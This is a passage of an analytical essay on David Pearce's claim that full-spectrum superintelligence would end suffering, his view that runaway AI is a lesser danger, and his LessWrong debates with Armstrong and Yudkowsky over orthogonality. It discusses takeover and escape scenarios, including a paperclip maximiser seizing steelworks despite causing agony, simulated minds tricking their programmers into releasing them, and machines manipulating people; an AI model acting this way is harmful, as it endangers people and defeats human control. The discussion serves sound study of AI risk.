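Researchers also disagree about what causes mirror-touch synaesthesia. *Visual perspective and body ownership modulate vicarious pain and touch*, a 2024 review, sets out two explanations, which could both be right: the brain areas for touch are overactive, or synaesthetes blur self and other and so attribute other people's sensations to themselves. Banissy and Ward (2013), in *Mechanisms of self-other representations and vicarious experiences of touch in mirror-touch synesthesia*, suggested that faulty monitoring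 of self and other may release a mirroring process that most brains suppress. If so, mirror-touch is partly a mistake about whose body is involved, which makes it a poor model for a mind that grasps other people's experiences accurately, since such a mind would know whose pain it was.

Pearce could reply that he meant existing synaesthetes only as a "tantalising hint". He called them "primitive" and thought that human limitations stop them from acting for the good of all. No study of humans can refute a claim about a mind that doesn't exist yet. But without the synaesthetes, he has no living example of shared pain making people kinder. He even gave an example in which understanding each other better would make people like each other less. If technology let people read one another's minds, he expected most of them to find it traumatic, because so many human thoughts are ill-natured. He thought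 society and most relationships "would collapse in acrimony rather than blossom".

### The hand in the fire

The fifth step leads from understanding agony to acting against it. Pearce doubted that the sentence "I'm in agony; but the agony doesn't matter" makes sense. People in agony know that it matters. He concluded that anyone who thinks *your* agony doesn't matter has failed to represent it adequately. A central question in his later debates was whether a mind could understand agony perfectly and remain unmoved.

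Pearce used an analogy to explain how knowledge could lead straight to action. Someone whose hand is in a fire pulls it out without first working out how facts alone could tell anyone what to do (the philosophical problem of deriving an "ought" from an "is"). He thought that the pain already contains the instruction "I-ought-not-to-be-in-this-dreadful-state". By extension, he wrote, perhaps a full-spectrum superintelligence would carry out "some sort of metaphorical hand-withdrawal" for every suffering being it could reach.

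The analogy helps explain why Pearce needed the first two steps, which concern agents who avoid their own suffering and get better at avoiding it as they become more intelligent. If a superintelligence felt everyone's pain as its own, its ordinary wish to avoid pain would become a wish to end everyone's pain. On this reading, the argument is more coherent than it first appears.

But a person whose hand is in the fire can't walk away from it, whereas a mind that felt distant pain through a special faculty could switch the faculty off. Pearce would say that the mind had then become ignorant and was no longer a full-spectrum superintelligence, but that is no reason for it to keep feeling the pain.

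Unlike pulling a hand from a fire, ending suffering across a galaxy would also take a great deal of planning, and a mind that felt everyone's agony at once might be unable to plan. People also sometimes act despite pain. A father may reach into a fire to save his child because he cares more about the child than about the pain. Likewise, feeling everyone's agony might give a superintelligence a strong reason to end it, but the superintelligence could still care more about other goals.

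The analogy also leaves open what the superintelligence would do. Pearce thought it might conceivably convert all the matter it could reach into "utilitronium", a hypothetical substance arranged to produce as much bliss as possible, and that this would end intelligent life.

### How sure Pearce was

Pearce stated parts of the argument with complete confidence. "Full-spectrum intelligence is friendly intelligence," he wrote, and such minds "couldn't wantonly hurt you, whether by neglect or design". Elsewhere he was much more careful. He called his list of six abilities provisional and his concept of superintelligence an idealisation, and he said it was "unclear" what his argument meant in practice. He described long-range prediction as "normally a fool's game" and predicted only "tentatively" that sentient life was converging on happiness.

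Pearce's confident claims are about a mind that he defined as grasping everyone's feelings and weighing them impartially, so it would be surprising if such a mind were cruel. He was cautious, with good reason, mostly about the future of real minds. He saw no grounds for believing that anyone could ever engineer a God "in the fullest sense of divinity". He also thought that humans had to survive long enough to become superintelligent themselves, and he considered human nature a greater threat to this than runaway AI.

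Near the end of the chapter, Pearce questioned his own picture of superintelligence. He observed that people tend to imagine superintelligence in their own image. Mathematical people picture a theorem-prover that might turn the world into a computer. More empathetic people picture "a cosmic mirror-touch synaesthete" that looks after creatures great and small, much like the superintelligence in his own argument. He wrote that the only honest answer was probably "we simply don't know", but two paragraphs later he told a story in which primitive sentience "is destined to become blissful supersentience".

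## Why Pearce thought runaway AI was not the main danger

Pearce published his 2012 argument in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection of essays and short critical replies to which the Singularity Institute's staff also contributed. Amnon Eden, James Moor, Johnny Søraker and Eric Steinhart edited the book, and Pearce wrote the introduction with three of them. The table of contents on Steinhart's website, *The Singularity Hypothesis*, lists a chapter by Muehlhauser and Salamon of the Institute directly after the introduction, and Yudkowsky's chapter on Friendly AI just before Pearce's.

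In the introduction, Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012) wrote that the consequences of machines more intelligent than humans would be "profound, and conceivably dire for humanity as we know it". Pearce therefore put his name to a warning much like the Institute's. In his own chapter, though, he ranked runaway AI below other dangers. His reasons, there and in later writing, amount to five claims:

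- Unaltered human nature, armed with modern weapons, is a greater threat.
- Suffering itself can lead to catastrophe, because compassionate people may decide to end life in order to end suffering.
- Digital computers are not conscious, so they will stay narrow and people will be able to outwit them.
- People will merge with AI rather than be replaced by it.
- "Friendly" AI should mean AI that is friendly to all sentient beings.

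Merging is reassuring only if the merged minds are benevolent, so that claim depends on Pearce's argument that intelligence would end suffering. Someone who rejected this argument could still accept the other four claims.

### Human nature and modern weapons

Pearce wrote that the "single biggest underlying threat" to sentient life came from "conserving human nature in its present guise" rather than from rogue software. He was thinking of men's evolved inclination to violence. By his count, men killed more than 100 million people in the twentieth century, and he thought they might kill more in the twenty-first.

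The Institute asked how to make an AI friendly, and Pearce asked the same question about people. He doubted civics lessons would be enough. A safe, long-lasting version of MDMA might work, but he thought the public would never accept "morality pills". Raising people's oxytocin would leave them open to exploitation by anyone who had avoided the treatment. He also thought nobody could make people reliably friendly by adjusting the connections in their brains or by giving them logical rules. Yudkowsky had long had a similar worry about writing values into a machine.

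Pearce preferred to change human nature genetically, but he called the timescale the biggest problem with all such proposals. He expected messy political compromises to be necessary "for centuries to come". (One stopgap he mentioned was electing only women, which he considered sociologically implausible.)

The slow timescale makes his ranking less useful as a guide to what people should do now. Suppose, using invented numbers, that weapons have a 0.1% chance of destroying civilisation each year, and that AI has a 10% chance of doing so at some point in the next 30 years. Weapons are the bigger threat over 300 years, with a total risk of about 26%, but their risk over the next 30 years is only about 3%. Someone who believed these figures could agree with Pearce about the biggest underlying threat and still work on AI first.

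Pearce's historical evidence also has limits. The Institute feared an event that would leave no survivors, and the wars of the twentieth century, which billions of people survived, provide little evidence about how likely that is.

The two dangers also make each other worse. If people are as competitive and violent as Pearce believed, they are likely to be careless when they race to build powerful machines. He also imagined wars fought with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons controlled by "narrow" AI, which is good only at particular tasks.

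### Compassionate people who might end life

Pearce thought idealists were more likely to wipe out humanity than "misanthropes, death-cults or psychologically unstable dictators". A negative utilitarian with expertise in bioweapons, nanorobotics or AI might decide that ending all life was the kindest thing to do. He quoted Yudkowsky's warning that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months.

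Taken literally, this would lower the IQ threshold by 20 points in 30 years. About one person in 2,300 has an IQ above 150, and about one in 44 has an IQ above 130. If the threshold fell from 150 to 130, roughly fifty times as many people would be clever enough to destroy the world, and any one of them who wanted to could do it.

In posts from before 2014 in *Social Media Unsorted Postings*, Pearce imagined that instructions for making a lethal, slow-acting and highly infectious germ had leaked to the public. He thought that only "a perpetual global totalitarianism" could hope to stop people using it, and that even this would probably fail. He argued that constitutionally happy people could not even conceive of making such a germ. He therefore called the biology of suffering a "deep underlying source of existential risk", meaning a risk to the survival of intelligent life.

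Pearce's own views are some evidence for his claim. In a September 2025 conversation published in *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness* (Pearce and Raal, 2025), he said he would press a hypothetical off-switch for all suffering, but that in practice he wants the law to protect the sanctity of life. So a gentle and thoughtful person can reach the conclusion that worries him. However, agreeing to press an imaginary switch is very different from making a plague, and Pearce gave no evidence that idealists are more dangerous than dictators.

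His remedy would also work better on people motivated by despair than on those motivated by compassion. A higher set-point might stop a miserable person from wanting everyone dead. But an idealist who wanted to end the suffering of factory-farmed pigs could be cheerful and still have the same reason to act as long as the pigs suffered. This danger would last until suffering had ended in other species too, which Pearce expects to take centuries.

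None of this is a reason to worry less about AI, because Pearce included AI among the tools that such an idealist might use. Someone able to give a powerful machine any goal could give it the goal of ending life. That machine would be another kind of unfriendly AI for the Institute to worry about.

Pearce's moral views also complicate what he means by a danger. In May 2025 he told the interviewer William Joy that Yudkowsky put the chance of AI soon wiping out all Darwinian life at more than 99%. Pearce said a superintelligence that did this would "elegantly align" with traditional negative utilitarianism, and continued, "Sadly, I think Eliezer is wrong." He has often said that humans must survive because only they can rescue other animals. But an AI that killed everything on Earth would leave no animals here to rescue, so the argument would apply only to suffering elsewhere in the universe.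 For Pearce, the worst outcome is that suffering continues, whereas the Institute fears losing everything that people value.

### Why Pearce expected people to outwit computers

Pearce bases his claim that computers will never be conscious on what philosophers and neuroscientists call the binding problem. Someone who watches a red ball roll across the floor sees a single moving object, although different brain cells respond to its colour, shape and motion. Nobody knows how the activity of billions of separate cells becomes one experience. Pearce pointed out to Raal that 330 million Americans communicate with each other without forming a single American mind.

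Pearce thinks that ordinary computers, which work with separate ones and zeros, can never solve this problem. On his theory, brains solve it through quantum superpositions, in which several possible states exist together as one. He acknowledged in his chapter that this was "not a mainstream view". The physicist Max Tegmark had estimated that a warm brain would destroy such a state within about a tenth of a trillionth of a second, supposedly far too soon for it to be useful. Pearce thinks that interference experiments on nervous systems could settle the matter.

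Even if he is right about consciousness, getting from there to safety takes several more steps:

1. Digital computers can't have unified conscious minds.
2. Without such a mind, a machine can't properly model its surroundings or understand other minds.
3. It will therefore be good at formal problems but bad at dealing with people.
4. If it turns against people, they will be able to outwit it.

Pearce wrote that a rogue AI of this kind would be vulnerable to "the low cunning of Machiavellian apes", meaning humans. He supported the second step with cases of brain damage. A person with motion blindness may see a lion in one place and then in another, but never see it moving. This is good evidence that binding is useful to animals, but not that a machine needs it, because a computer can calculate the lion's speed from two photographs.

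In a later parable in *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, Pearce (2020) imagined people who discover that they live in a computer simulation and then become superintelligent. To escape, they would have to understand their programmers' world and trick the programmers into helping them. He compared this to characters in a video game persuading the player to build physical copies of them. He thought the obstacles might be impossible to overcome, though he could not rule out an escape.

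The characters in the game are in a much worse position than a real AI. They have no information about the player, while developers train AI on enormous amounts of human writing, which already describes the world outside the computer. Developers also connect AI to the internet and act on its advice.

The Institute answers that a machine must plan effectively to be dangerous, and that it can do this without being conscious. Yudkowsky's "optimization process" could pursue its goals without feeling anything. The organisation's more recent view is in *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its two guesses are that today's AIs are "probably not conscious" and that subjective experience "isn't necessary for superintelligence". So the Institute's successor can agree with Pearce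 about present machines and still think that later ones could kill everyone.

Pearce replied to Joy that consciousness must have effects, since otherwise he could not be describing his own. This is a good argument that experience affects what humans do, but a machine might do the same things without it. In his chapter, Pearce quoted the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who thought that asking whether a computer can think was no more interesting than asking whether a submarine can swim. Pearce thought this was too dismissive, but it seems about right as a point about danger, because a machine could be dangerous whether or not it thinks.

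Pearce's argument is stronger when it is about knowing what experiences are like. A being that has never felt anything may be unable to learn what fear is like, and by his definition it could never be a full-spectrum superintelligence. But it wouldn't need that knowledge to shut down a power grid.

Pearce conceded much of this. In 2012 he accepted that a machine without feelings could fill the universe with bliss or misery, and he repeated this in an interview with Joy, calling the machine a "Zombie ASI" (an artificial superintelligence with no experiences). A machine that could rearrange all the matter within reach would be powerful enough to destroy humanity, even if there were things it didn't understand. Yet in the same interview Pearce predicted that there would be "no zombie putsch or paperclip explosion". Both statements can be true if nobody ever builds such a machine or if its makers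 keep control of it, but he didn't explain why either was likely.

### How the forecast has held up

Pearce's forecast of what computers will be able to do can be tested separately from his theory of consciousness. In 2012 he wrote that greater processing power would "clearly" speed up only one of his six kinds of intelligence, the mathematical and linguistic kind that IQ tests measure. He thought the effect on the other five, including the ability to understand other people, was "murkier".

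Pearce therefore expected AI to succeed in mathematics. Software is similar, because he thought computer science depended on the same kind of intelligence. AI systems can now prove difficult theorems and write long programs. This doesn't contradict Pearce's list, but it shows that machines can carry out complicated plans, which is the ability that worries the Institute.

The word "narrow" has proved less accurate. A single language model can write a program, translate a contract and explain a medical diagnosis. It makes mistakes in all of these, but it is far from limited to one kind of task.

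Social reasoning is the most important test of whether people could outwit a machine, and language is the hardest part of it for Pearce to explain. In 2012 he described language as a thoroughly social skill that depends on understanding what speakers intend, and said that even articulate autistic people can struggle with it for this reason. On this view, unconscious machines should be poor at conversation, but today's language models are fluent. In 2025 he told Joy that the transformer revolution had "blindsided" him along with everyone else. He even expected that "zombie AI" would soon argue for abolitionism "more convincingly than biological sentients, including me". To persuade people, a machine must have some working model of what they believe and what might change their minds. A machine that can argue for abolitionism better than Pearce, who has been doing so for thirty years, may not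 be easy to trick.

None of this shows that a machine feels anything, and Pearce's theory of binding could still be correct. He had also qualified his position in 2012, when he warned that humans "underestimate the risks of zombie infestation at our peril", because people could program or train unconscious machines to manipulate others. But if he is right that language models are unconscious, the range of tasks they can do undermines his inference that unconscious machines lack general ability. His reassurance about runaway AI relied on that inference.

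### Merging with machines

Pearce expected people to be the "driving force" of the intelligence explosion. They would use AI to simulate changes to their genes, make themselves more intelligent, and then build better AI to help with the next round. Brain chips would supply whatever formal knowledge they needed. He thought the likely result was "symbiosis with AI followed by metamorphosis, not simple replacement".

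In 2020 Pearce called the alternatives "FUSION" and "REPLACEMENT". The inventor Ray Kurzweil's version of fusion includes copying human minds into computers. Pearce rejects this because he thinks the copies would have no experiences. Pearce's own version keeps a biological brain at the centre. He told Raal that people would upgrade themselves "so that we can do everything our machines can do and more".

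The difficulty is that programmers can copy, edit and test software quickly and cheaply, while proper trials of genetic enhancement in long-lived humans would take decades. Pearce acknowledged this, but he expected "biohackers" to skip the trials and experiment on themselves.

Nourbakhsh, in his commentary on Pearce's chapter, doubted that editing our own genomes would go well. Carmakers test brakes as thoroughly as they can, he wrote, but a rare combination of conditions still caused brake failures in the Toyota Prius, and a human being is vastly more complicated than a car. In the 1980s, roboticists tried to build intelligence in layers, but each new layer caused errors in the ones below, and the money ran out before they could fix those errors. People who edited their own genomes might likewise spend all their time undoing side effects.

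Nourbakhsh also thought that biohackers would need an "Everything Engine", a computer able to simulate a whole person and predict the results of any change. He pointed out that the AI version of the Singularity requires the same invention. If he is right, people would have to survive the arrival of something like the technology the Institute feared before they could safely merge with computers to keep up with it.

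Pearce expected gene editing and AI to advance together, with each improvement in AI making people more capable too. Progress since 2012 has not supported that forecast. He predicted then that kits for editing one's own genes would be trivially cheap by the end of the next decade. But in May 2025 he told Joy that the reproductive revolution was "stalled" after the scandal over gene-edited babies in China, and that routine gene therapy to raise people's mood was "decades away at best". Meanwhile, AI's progress had surprised him.

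Even successfully merging with AI would not make anyone kinder. A violent man with a superintelligent chip in his brain would still be violent, and by Pearce's own argument about human nature, he would be much more dangerous. Pearce answered that full-spectrum superintelligences would understand other people's suffering and act to prevent it. Without that assumption, merging would give enormous power to humans, whom he considered the greatest threat to sentient life.

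### Friendly to whom?

Pearce's last objection was that people who hoped for a "human-friendly" superintelligence were favouring their own species. He compared them to Nazi researchers worrying whether a superintelligence would be "Aryan-friendly". He wrote that a factory-farmed pig is at least as sentient as a toddler who can't yet talk. His proposed standard was "Sentience-Friendly AI", which would be friendly to every being that can feel.

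This is a moral claim, and it does not depend on intelligence tending to produce compassion. If intelligence had no such tendency, the claim would be more urgent, because animals could not rely on a superintelligence to notice them. But Pearce's description of the Institute's view is only partly fair. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky used "Friendly" to mean "benevolent", with no obvious restriction to humans. The restriction is clearer in "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", his 2004 proposal that an AI should follow what better-informed humans would want.

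Pearce doubted that Yudkowsky's proposal would produce a single answer. Nearly everyone might agree to it while meaning different things by it, and some further procedure would then have to reconcile their interpretations. Many people's beliefs also contradict each other or are false. Pearce added that if psychological hedonism is roughly correct, an AI that found out what people really wanted might turn them all into blissful matter, which Yudkowsky did not intend.

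He suggested raising everyone's hedonic set-point as an alternative or an addition, since people could then be much happier without agreeing about values. But he conceded that there would not be time for this if an intelligence explosion were as close as some expected. Happier people would also be no safer from an AI with the wrong goal.

Pearce's objection is strongest for animals. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, pigs count only as much as better-informed humans would want them to. If those humans cared deeply about pigs, the AI would protect the pigs, and the two standards might lead to much the same future. If they still preferred cheap pork, the AI could keep factory farms running for as long as there were people to feed, which Pearce's standard rules out whatever humans prefer.

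Extending friendliness to all sentient beings doesn't make the AI easier to build. Pearce asked whether such friendliness meant "high-tech Jainism", gradients of bliss or something much stranger, and didn't settle on an answer. He warned that even an instruction as simple as "Minimise suffering, maximise happiness!" might lead a machine to do things most people would find repugnant. The Institute had a very similar reason for thinking Friendly AI would be hard.

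The designers of a sentience-friendly AI would also have to decide which things are sentient. If they accepted Pearce's theory, the AI would ignore anything that happened to minds running on digital computers, even if it were itself running billions of them in agony. Pearce told Raal that being wrong about this theory would "profoundly affect the abolitionist project", but that he was personally "unworried".

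## The LessWrong debates of 2012 and 2013

Between May 2012 and the spring of 2013, Pearce and supporters of the Singularity Institute had three discussions on LessWrong, a website about rational thinking that Yudkowsky founded. They disagreed about whether a superintelligence would care about suffering. Most of the people who replied to Pearce used pseudonyms. He was more cautious in these discussions than in his chapter, and his concessions leave much of the Institute's warning unrefuted.

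### Armstrong's defence of orthogonality

In May 2012 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, posted a draft of *General purpose intelligence*. He wrote it for people who assume that a clever enough AI would work out the right morality. The final version, Armstrong (2013), appeared in the journal *Analysis and Metaphysics*. He defended a slightly narrower thesis than Bostrom's, one that ruled out from the start the kinds of exception Bostrom had allowed for.

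Armstrong began with a mind that could exist in theory, AIXI, a mathematical ideal with unlimited computing power that pursues whatever goal its designers supply as successfully as any agent could. One commenter objected that AIXI can only maximise a signal that reaches its senses, so nobody can just give it a goal about paperclips in the outside world. Armstrong accepted the correction. But he also argued, without relying on AIXI, that anyone who thinks a certain goal can't go with high intelligence has to believe that a whole society, with a million years and enormous resources, would fail to build an efficient machine with that goal.

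He then turned to machines about as intelligent as people. Human beings already pursue a vast range of goals, and Armstrong's examples included saints, serial killers, "instinctive accountants" and people who eat parts of themselves. People will also work hard and cleverly at almost any task if someone holds a gun to their head, although the threat doesn't change their intelligence. He suggested that designers could build both the gunman and the threatened person into one machine. A simple program would check progress towards the goal and threaten to erase the rest of the AI if it fell short.

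Armstrong called the opposing view about superintelligent machines convergence, the claim that every superintelligence humans design will end up with one of a few goals. He thought this very unlikely. Designers who expected their machine's goals to drift would try to prevent it, so the drift would have to happen despite their best efforts. He also asked why design mistakes should narrow the range of goals rather than widen it. He repeated an online commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

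His argument about Oracles became important in the later debate. An Oracle is a superintelligent AI that only answers questions, including questions about what would happen if someone took a certain action. Suppose a machine of ordinary human intelligence has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It lists possible actions, asks the Oracle how many paperclips each would produce, and picks the best. Together the two machines would act like a superintelligent paperclip maximiser, even though the Oracle doesn't have that goal. So anyone who thinks a superintelligence can't have such a goal must also think that nobody could build an Oracle.

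One commenter suggested that goals might still converge if a mind had to be good at philosophy to improve itself beyond a certain point, and if being good at philosophy also led to one particular goal. Armstrong replied that he was arguing only that convergence was very unlikely, and asked why philosophical ability should have this effect if mathematical ability doesn't. The commenter answered that philosophers dislike arbitrariness, and that "the ultimate philosopher" might find every goal arbitrary except pursuing pleasure and avoiding pain.

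This suggestion is close to Pearce's conclusion, and it doesn't depend on empathy. But as another commenter pointed out, an agent that already has a goal can't further that goal by switching to a less arbitrary one. The suggestion is more plausible for humans, who often have no settled goals and use philosophy to find some.

### The convergence conjecture

Pearce replied to Armstrong's post with what he called the convergence conjecture. He suggested that sentient beings who could rewrite their own genes and control their reward circuitry might all raise their hedonic set-points and live on gradients of intelligent happiness.

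Pearce's example was heroin. People have very different life plans before they try it, but their opioid pathways are similar, so he argued that first-time users are "at risk of converging on a common outcome". He thought full control over pleasure might have a similar effect on sentient minds in general.

The heroin example shows that a shared reward system can override a person's other goals. But heroin changes what people want, and many refuse it because they can foresee the change. Armstrong expected intelligent agents to protect their goals in the same way. Heroin users also don't converge on ending other people's suffering. Pearce agreed that intelligent beings wouldn't all become the equivalent of addicts, and mentioned natural selection as one reason. So he needed more than the attraction of pleasure to explain why they would choose gradients of bliss.

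Pearce also quoted the physicist Frank Wilczek, who had imagined a future mind that finds its best possible states and relives them forever. To enjoy a discovery fully again, the mind would have to suppress its memory of the first time. Wilczek thought such a mind would suit a kind of computer that uses no energy, but such a computer can't store new memories, so the mind could not learn or adapt. It would be very happy but could not help anyone else. This is similar to the endless repetition that Yudkowsky had warned about in *Value is Fragile*, and very different from intelligent gradients of bliss.

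Pearce accepted that orthogonality was plausible for an AI if the Institute's picture of an intelligence explosion was correct, and he said only that people didn't yet know enough to rule convergence out. His conjecture, as a claim about what sentient beings would probably do, is compatible with orthogonality. The practical question is whether self-editing biological minds become superintelligent before machines do. Pearce expected them to, and he said on LessWrong that convergence was "more credible" for people who shared that expectation.

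### Jane's hamburger

The longest of the three debates began in the comments on the *Decision Theory FAQ*, which Luke Muehlhauser and a user called crazy88 published in 2013. The FAQ introduced theories of how people should choose and described what a perfectly rational agent would do. One of its examples was Jane, who was choosing a burger. Pearce, who is vegan, objected that Jane was irrational because she had ignored a cow's much stronger preference not to be harmed. The argument was well under way by March. HedWeb's *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014) collects Pearce's side of it.

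A user called Larks replied that on LessWrong "rationality" meant getting what you want and believing what is true, and that neither determines what you should want. Suppose a beef burger is worth 5 to Jane and a veggie burger is worth 4, while being slaughtered is worth −100 to the cow. If Jane counts only her own preferences, she should choose beef. If she also counts the cow's, beef scores −95 and she should choose the veggie burger. She applies decision theory correctly in both cases. Pearce told another critic that the issue was whose preferences to include.

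Pearce argued for including everyone's preferences by comparing other people with one's future self. In his example, Jill saves for her old age, although she can't feel how badly she will want the money then. Pearce argued that if she lived in a slave-owning society, she should likewise take her slaves' wish for freedom into account. Her inability to feel that wish is a limit on her knowledge and doesn't make the wish any weaker.

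This is a good reply to someone who discounts other people's preferences because they seem faint. It is less effective against a slave-owner who knows exactly how much the slaves want to be free and doesn't care. Jill saves because she already cares about what happens to her later, but the comparison gives no such motive to someone who cares nothing for slaves.

The user pragmatist offered a different argument for the same conclusion. If it is true that harming cows is bad, then anyone who wants true beliefs should believe it, and a person who believes an act is bad should not do it, other things being equal. This argument depends on there being moral truths that apply to everyone, whereas Pearce thought his own did not. He also told pragmatist that he wasn't asking for every creature to be given equal weight, since the interests of a pig or a human should always come before those of a mosquito.

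### The machine that only counts paperclips

Yudkowsky joined the discussion and argued that moral truths would not motivate every mind. He believes moral statements can be true, but he thought a powerful machine could know these truths, and know that it was making people miserable, and still make paperclips. He thought it would choose paperclips again if someone let it choose a new goal.

Pearce asked how anyone could come to see paperclips as supremely valuable. Experimenters might use electrodes, conditioning and indoctrination to make a person love paperclips above everything else, but that love would depend on links between the person's idea of a paperclip and their pleasure centres. Cutting the links or blocking them with drugs would remove the appeal. Pearce thought that an intelligent "paperclip fetishist" would learn enough neuroscience to see this, and would stop believing that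 paperclips were valuable in themselves. By contrast, he thought agony was bad whatever it was about.

But learning what causes a feeling doesn't usually make it go away. A father can go on loving his daughter even if he knows that his love depends on hormones and the brain's reward system, and that a drug could remove it.

The comparison to a fetishist also fails because pleasure and pain play no part in the motives of Yudkowsky's machine, as a user called Sarokrae pointed out. Yudkowsky agreed and explained that the machine has an accurate model of what each action would lead to, and always takes the action it expects to produce the most paperclips.

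Suppose the machine can make 1 million paperclips by buying steel, or 8 million by seizing every steelworks, which would cause agony to thousands of people. It correctly predicts the agony, and also predicts that the victims will fight back and destroy half its output. It seizes the steelworks because it would still get 4 million paperclips. If the victims could destroy nine-tenths of its output, it would get only 800,000, so it would buy the steel instead. In both cases, it uses its knowledge of pain only to predict how many paperclips it will get.

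Yudkowsky then challenged Pearce to say what such a machine would be unable to know. He listed three abilities:

1. Predicting how many paperclips an action would lead to.
2. Finding plans that would lead to unusually many.
3. Predicting which minds would be good at all three of these tasks, if someone built them.

These abilities concern only facts. A machine that had them would become a paperclip maximiser as soon as someone connected its answers to something that could act on them. To rule out such a machine, Pearce would have to say that a superintelligence could not know the answers.

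Armstrong recognised this as a version of his own argument about Oracles. Yudkowsky thought his own version was harder to escape, because someone who believes that intelligence brings goodness can answer Armstrong's by saying that an Oracle would also become good and refuse to help. Armstrong agreed that Yudkowsky's version was ultimately better, but thought it needed more work because getting useful answers out of a general AI might not be simple.

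Another commenter suggested that a machine with a broad enough understanding of the world would not keep a narrow goal. The commenter also asked how a machine could be sure that its goal would survive repeated upgrades, since each version would have to predict a more intelligent successor. Keeping a goal stable is a real engineering problem, but if the machine failed to solve it, its goal could change in any direction, and there is no particular reason to expect a change towards compassion.

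### Predicting agony, feeling it and caring about it

Pearce still thought that a machine could not fully understand agony and go on causing it. He wrote that anyone not profoundly disturbed by torture "simply hasn't understood it". Another user replied that anyone who doesn't want to maximise paperclips hasn't understood their ineffable appeal. Much of the argument depended on the meaning of "understand", which had at least three senses.

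| Sense of "understand" | Example | What follows for the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting | Knowing who will scream, flee or fight back | It can cause agony and remain indifferent |
| Experiencing | Knowing what the agony feels like | This is the disputed case |
| Being moved | Wanting the agony to stop | It has some reason not to cause it |

If understanding means predicting, Yudkowsky is right. Pearce himself told the user shminux that a psychopath can often predict other people's behaviour better than they can, and that this is one reason humans can build slaughterhouses and death camps.

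If understanding agony means being moved by it, Pearce's conclusion follows almost by definition. But caring about other people's agony only gives the machine a reason not to cause it, and the machine might have a stronger reason to make paperclips. One commenter pointed out that humans sometimes choose to suffer for something they value, and that a paperclip maximiser might do the same. A machine that doesn't care at all would lack this kind of understanding, but it could still plan well enough to be dangerous.

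The main disagreement was about experience. Pearce compared pain to a bat's echolocation. Someone could know every physical fact about how a bat finds its way and still not know what echolocating is like. As in his chapter, he thought a superintelligence would need to know what pain is like, and that anyone who knew this would be disturbed, because agony is inherently disturbing.

Yudkowsky tried to explain why it seems so obvious that a machine that understood happiness would pursue it. On his account, the compelling quality of happiness is how the brain represents its own instruction to seek something. Pearce uses a brain that obeys this instruction to imagine the machine, so it seems to him that the machine would obey it too. But the machine could know what the instruction does without following it, just as a programmer can read a program without running it. Yudkowsky added that if understanding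 a motive required sharing it, no human could understand a conscious paperclip maximiser without wanting to make paperclips.

Pearce doubted that a feeling of "clippiness" unrelated to pleasure and pain could exist. If it did, he thought people might add something to their brains to feel it, but he couldn't say how they would then choose between the two kinds of value. "I'm floundering here," he wrote, though his best guess remained that the natural world has only one scale of value.

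In his best reply, Pearce returned to the difference between wanting and liking that he had described in the manifesto. He argued that heroin can produce bliss without desire, and that other changes to the brain can produce desire without pleasure. This is a problem for Yudkowsky if happiness is only an instruction to seek something. Yudkowsky admitted that he was reaching the limits of what he could say with confidence, but suggested that people want heroin again after it wears off because they remember the bliss.

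The same evidence is also a problem for Pearce. If a mind can feel bliss without wanting anything, then it can have a feeling without being moved by it. Pain might be different, but Pearce would have to show that it is. One commenter, trying to state Pearce's view in its strongest form, mentioned the philosopher David Lewis's idea of "mad pain", which feels like ordinary pain but has none of its usual effects on behaviour. Some philosophers deny that this would be pain at all.

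Even if all pain motivates, pain in one part of a machine might not motivate the whole machine. The user Kawoomba argued that a machine predicting human behaviour in enough detail would have to run something like a human mind inside itself, and that this part would really suffer. Another user replied that the machine would carry on as before unless the suffering part could influence its plans. Pearce could answer that a mind like this is not unified, so the machine as a whole doesn't feel the pain. But then neither the agony the machine causes nor the agony inside it would stop it.

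Pearce also compared the paperclip maximiser to an inventor building a perpetual motion machine, who would stop on grasping the second law of thermodynamics. But the inventor would stop because the law means the machine can't work, and learning what agony feels like would give the maximiser no reason to think its factories won't work. Pearce added that the maximiser would stop if it were itself in unbearable agony. That may be true if it can feel pain and has a motive to avoid it, but it is little reason to think that a maximiser would stop if it only knew about other people's pain.

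He similarly argued that a sadist who enjoys watching a victim panic has misrepresented the panic, because his own pleasure colours his idea of it. He noted that stimulating part of the brain can make everything seem funny, and imagined a parent in that state laughing as their child drowned. The parent's amusement does seem to distort what is happening. But some sadists enjoy their victims' suffering because they know how terrible it is, and would be disappointed to learn that the victim had enjoyed it. They would have to understand the suffering fairly well to enjoy it for that reason.

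### What each side conceded

Pearce repeated the concession from his chapter that a machine without experiences could be catastrophic. He told a user called Kyre that "narrow" superintelligences might turn cows and humans into paperclips without insight into what they were doing. He accepted that a paperclip maximiser might have no motive to learn about pleasure and pain, just as a heroin addict may have no interest in anything except heroin. But he would not call it superintelligent, and asked whether it was "just polymorphic malware", meaning malicious software that keeps changing its form.

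Renaming the machine would not make it safer. A user called ArisKatsaris suspected that the whole dispute about understanding was verbal, but it is partly substantive, because people disagree about whether a conscious superintelligence that felt others' pain would try to stop it.

Yudkowsky made concessions too. He said he "used to be a Pearcean", had read Pearce's work at 16, and had grown up accepting a kind of duty to become as happy as possible. He said he rejected the theory behind that duty in 2003, when he thought he finally understood why happiness seems compelling. He still wanted a future in which very intelligent beings are happy most of the time, but no longer thought they had to be extremely happy all of the time.

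So he recognised his younger self in the view he was attacking. He was also exasperated, and at one point reported having said "Aargh!" out loud. He accused Pearce of mistaking his own confusion about happiness for evidence that happiness must motivate every mind. Pearce replied that he might be making that mistake, but that his mind was not special, so the pleasure he found valuable was probably valuable in general. This inference is reasonable for other animals with similar brains, but a paperclip maximiser is interesting because it would not be built like them.

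### Does pain give everyone a reason?

The argument resumed that spring in comments on *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky's 2013 paper on how quickly a self-improving machine could become more capable. One commenter accepted that a paperclip maximiser might be able to imagine many arguments against causing pain, but saw no reason any of them should convince it. An argument about what someone should do has to connect with something they already care about in order to persuade them.

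Pearce replied that, for biological minds that feel pleasure and pain, he saw a strong case that rational agents would phase out suffering wherever they could reach, unless people began to care about fewer beings. He still struggled with the idea of a superintelligent paperclip maximiser, but he agreed that if such a machine was possible and even probable, the orthogonality thesis was "most likely true".

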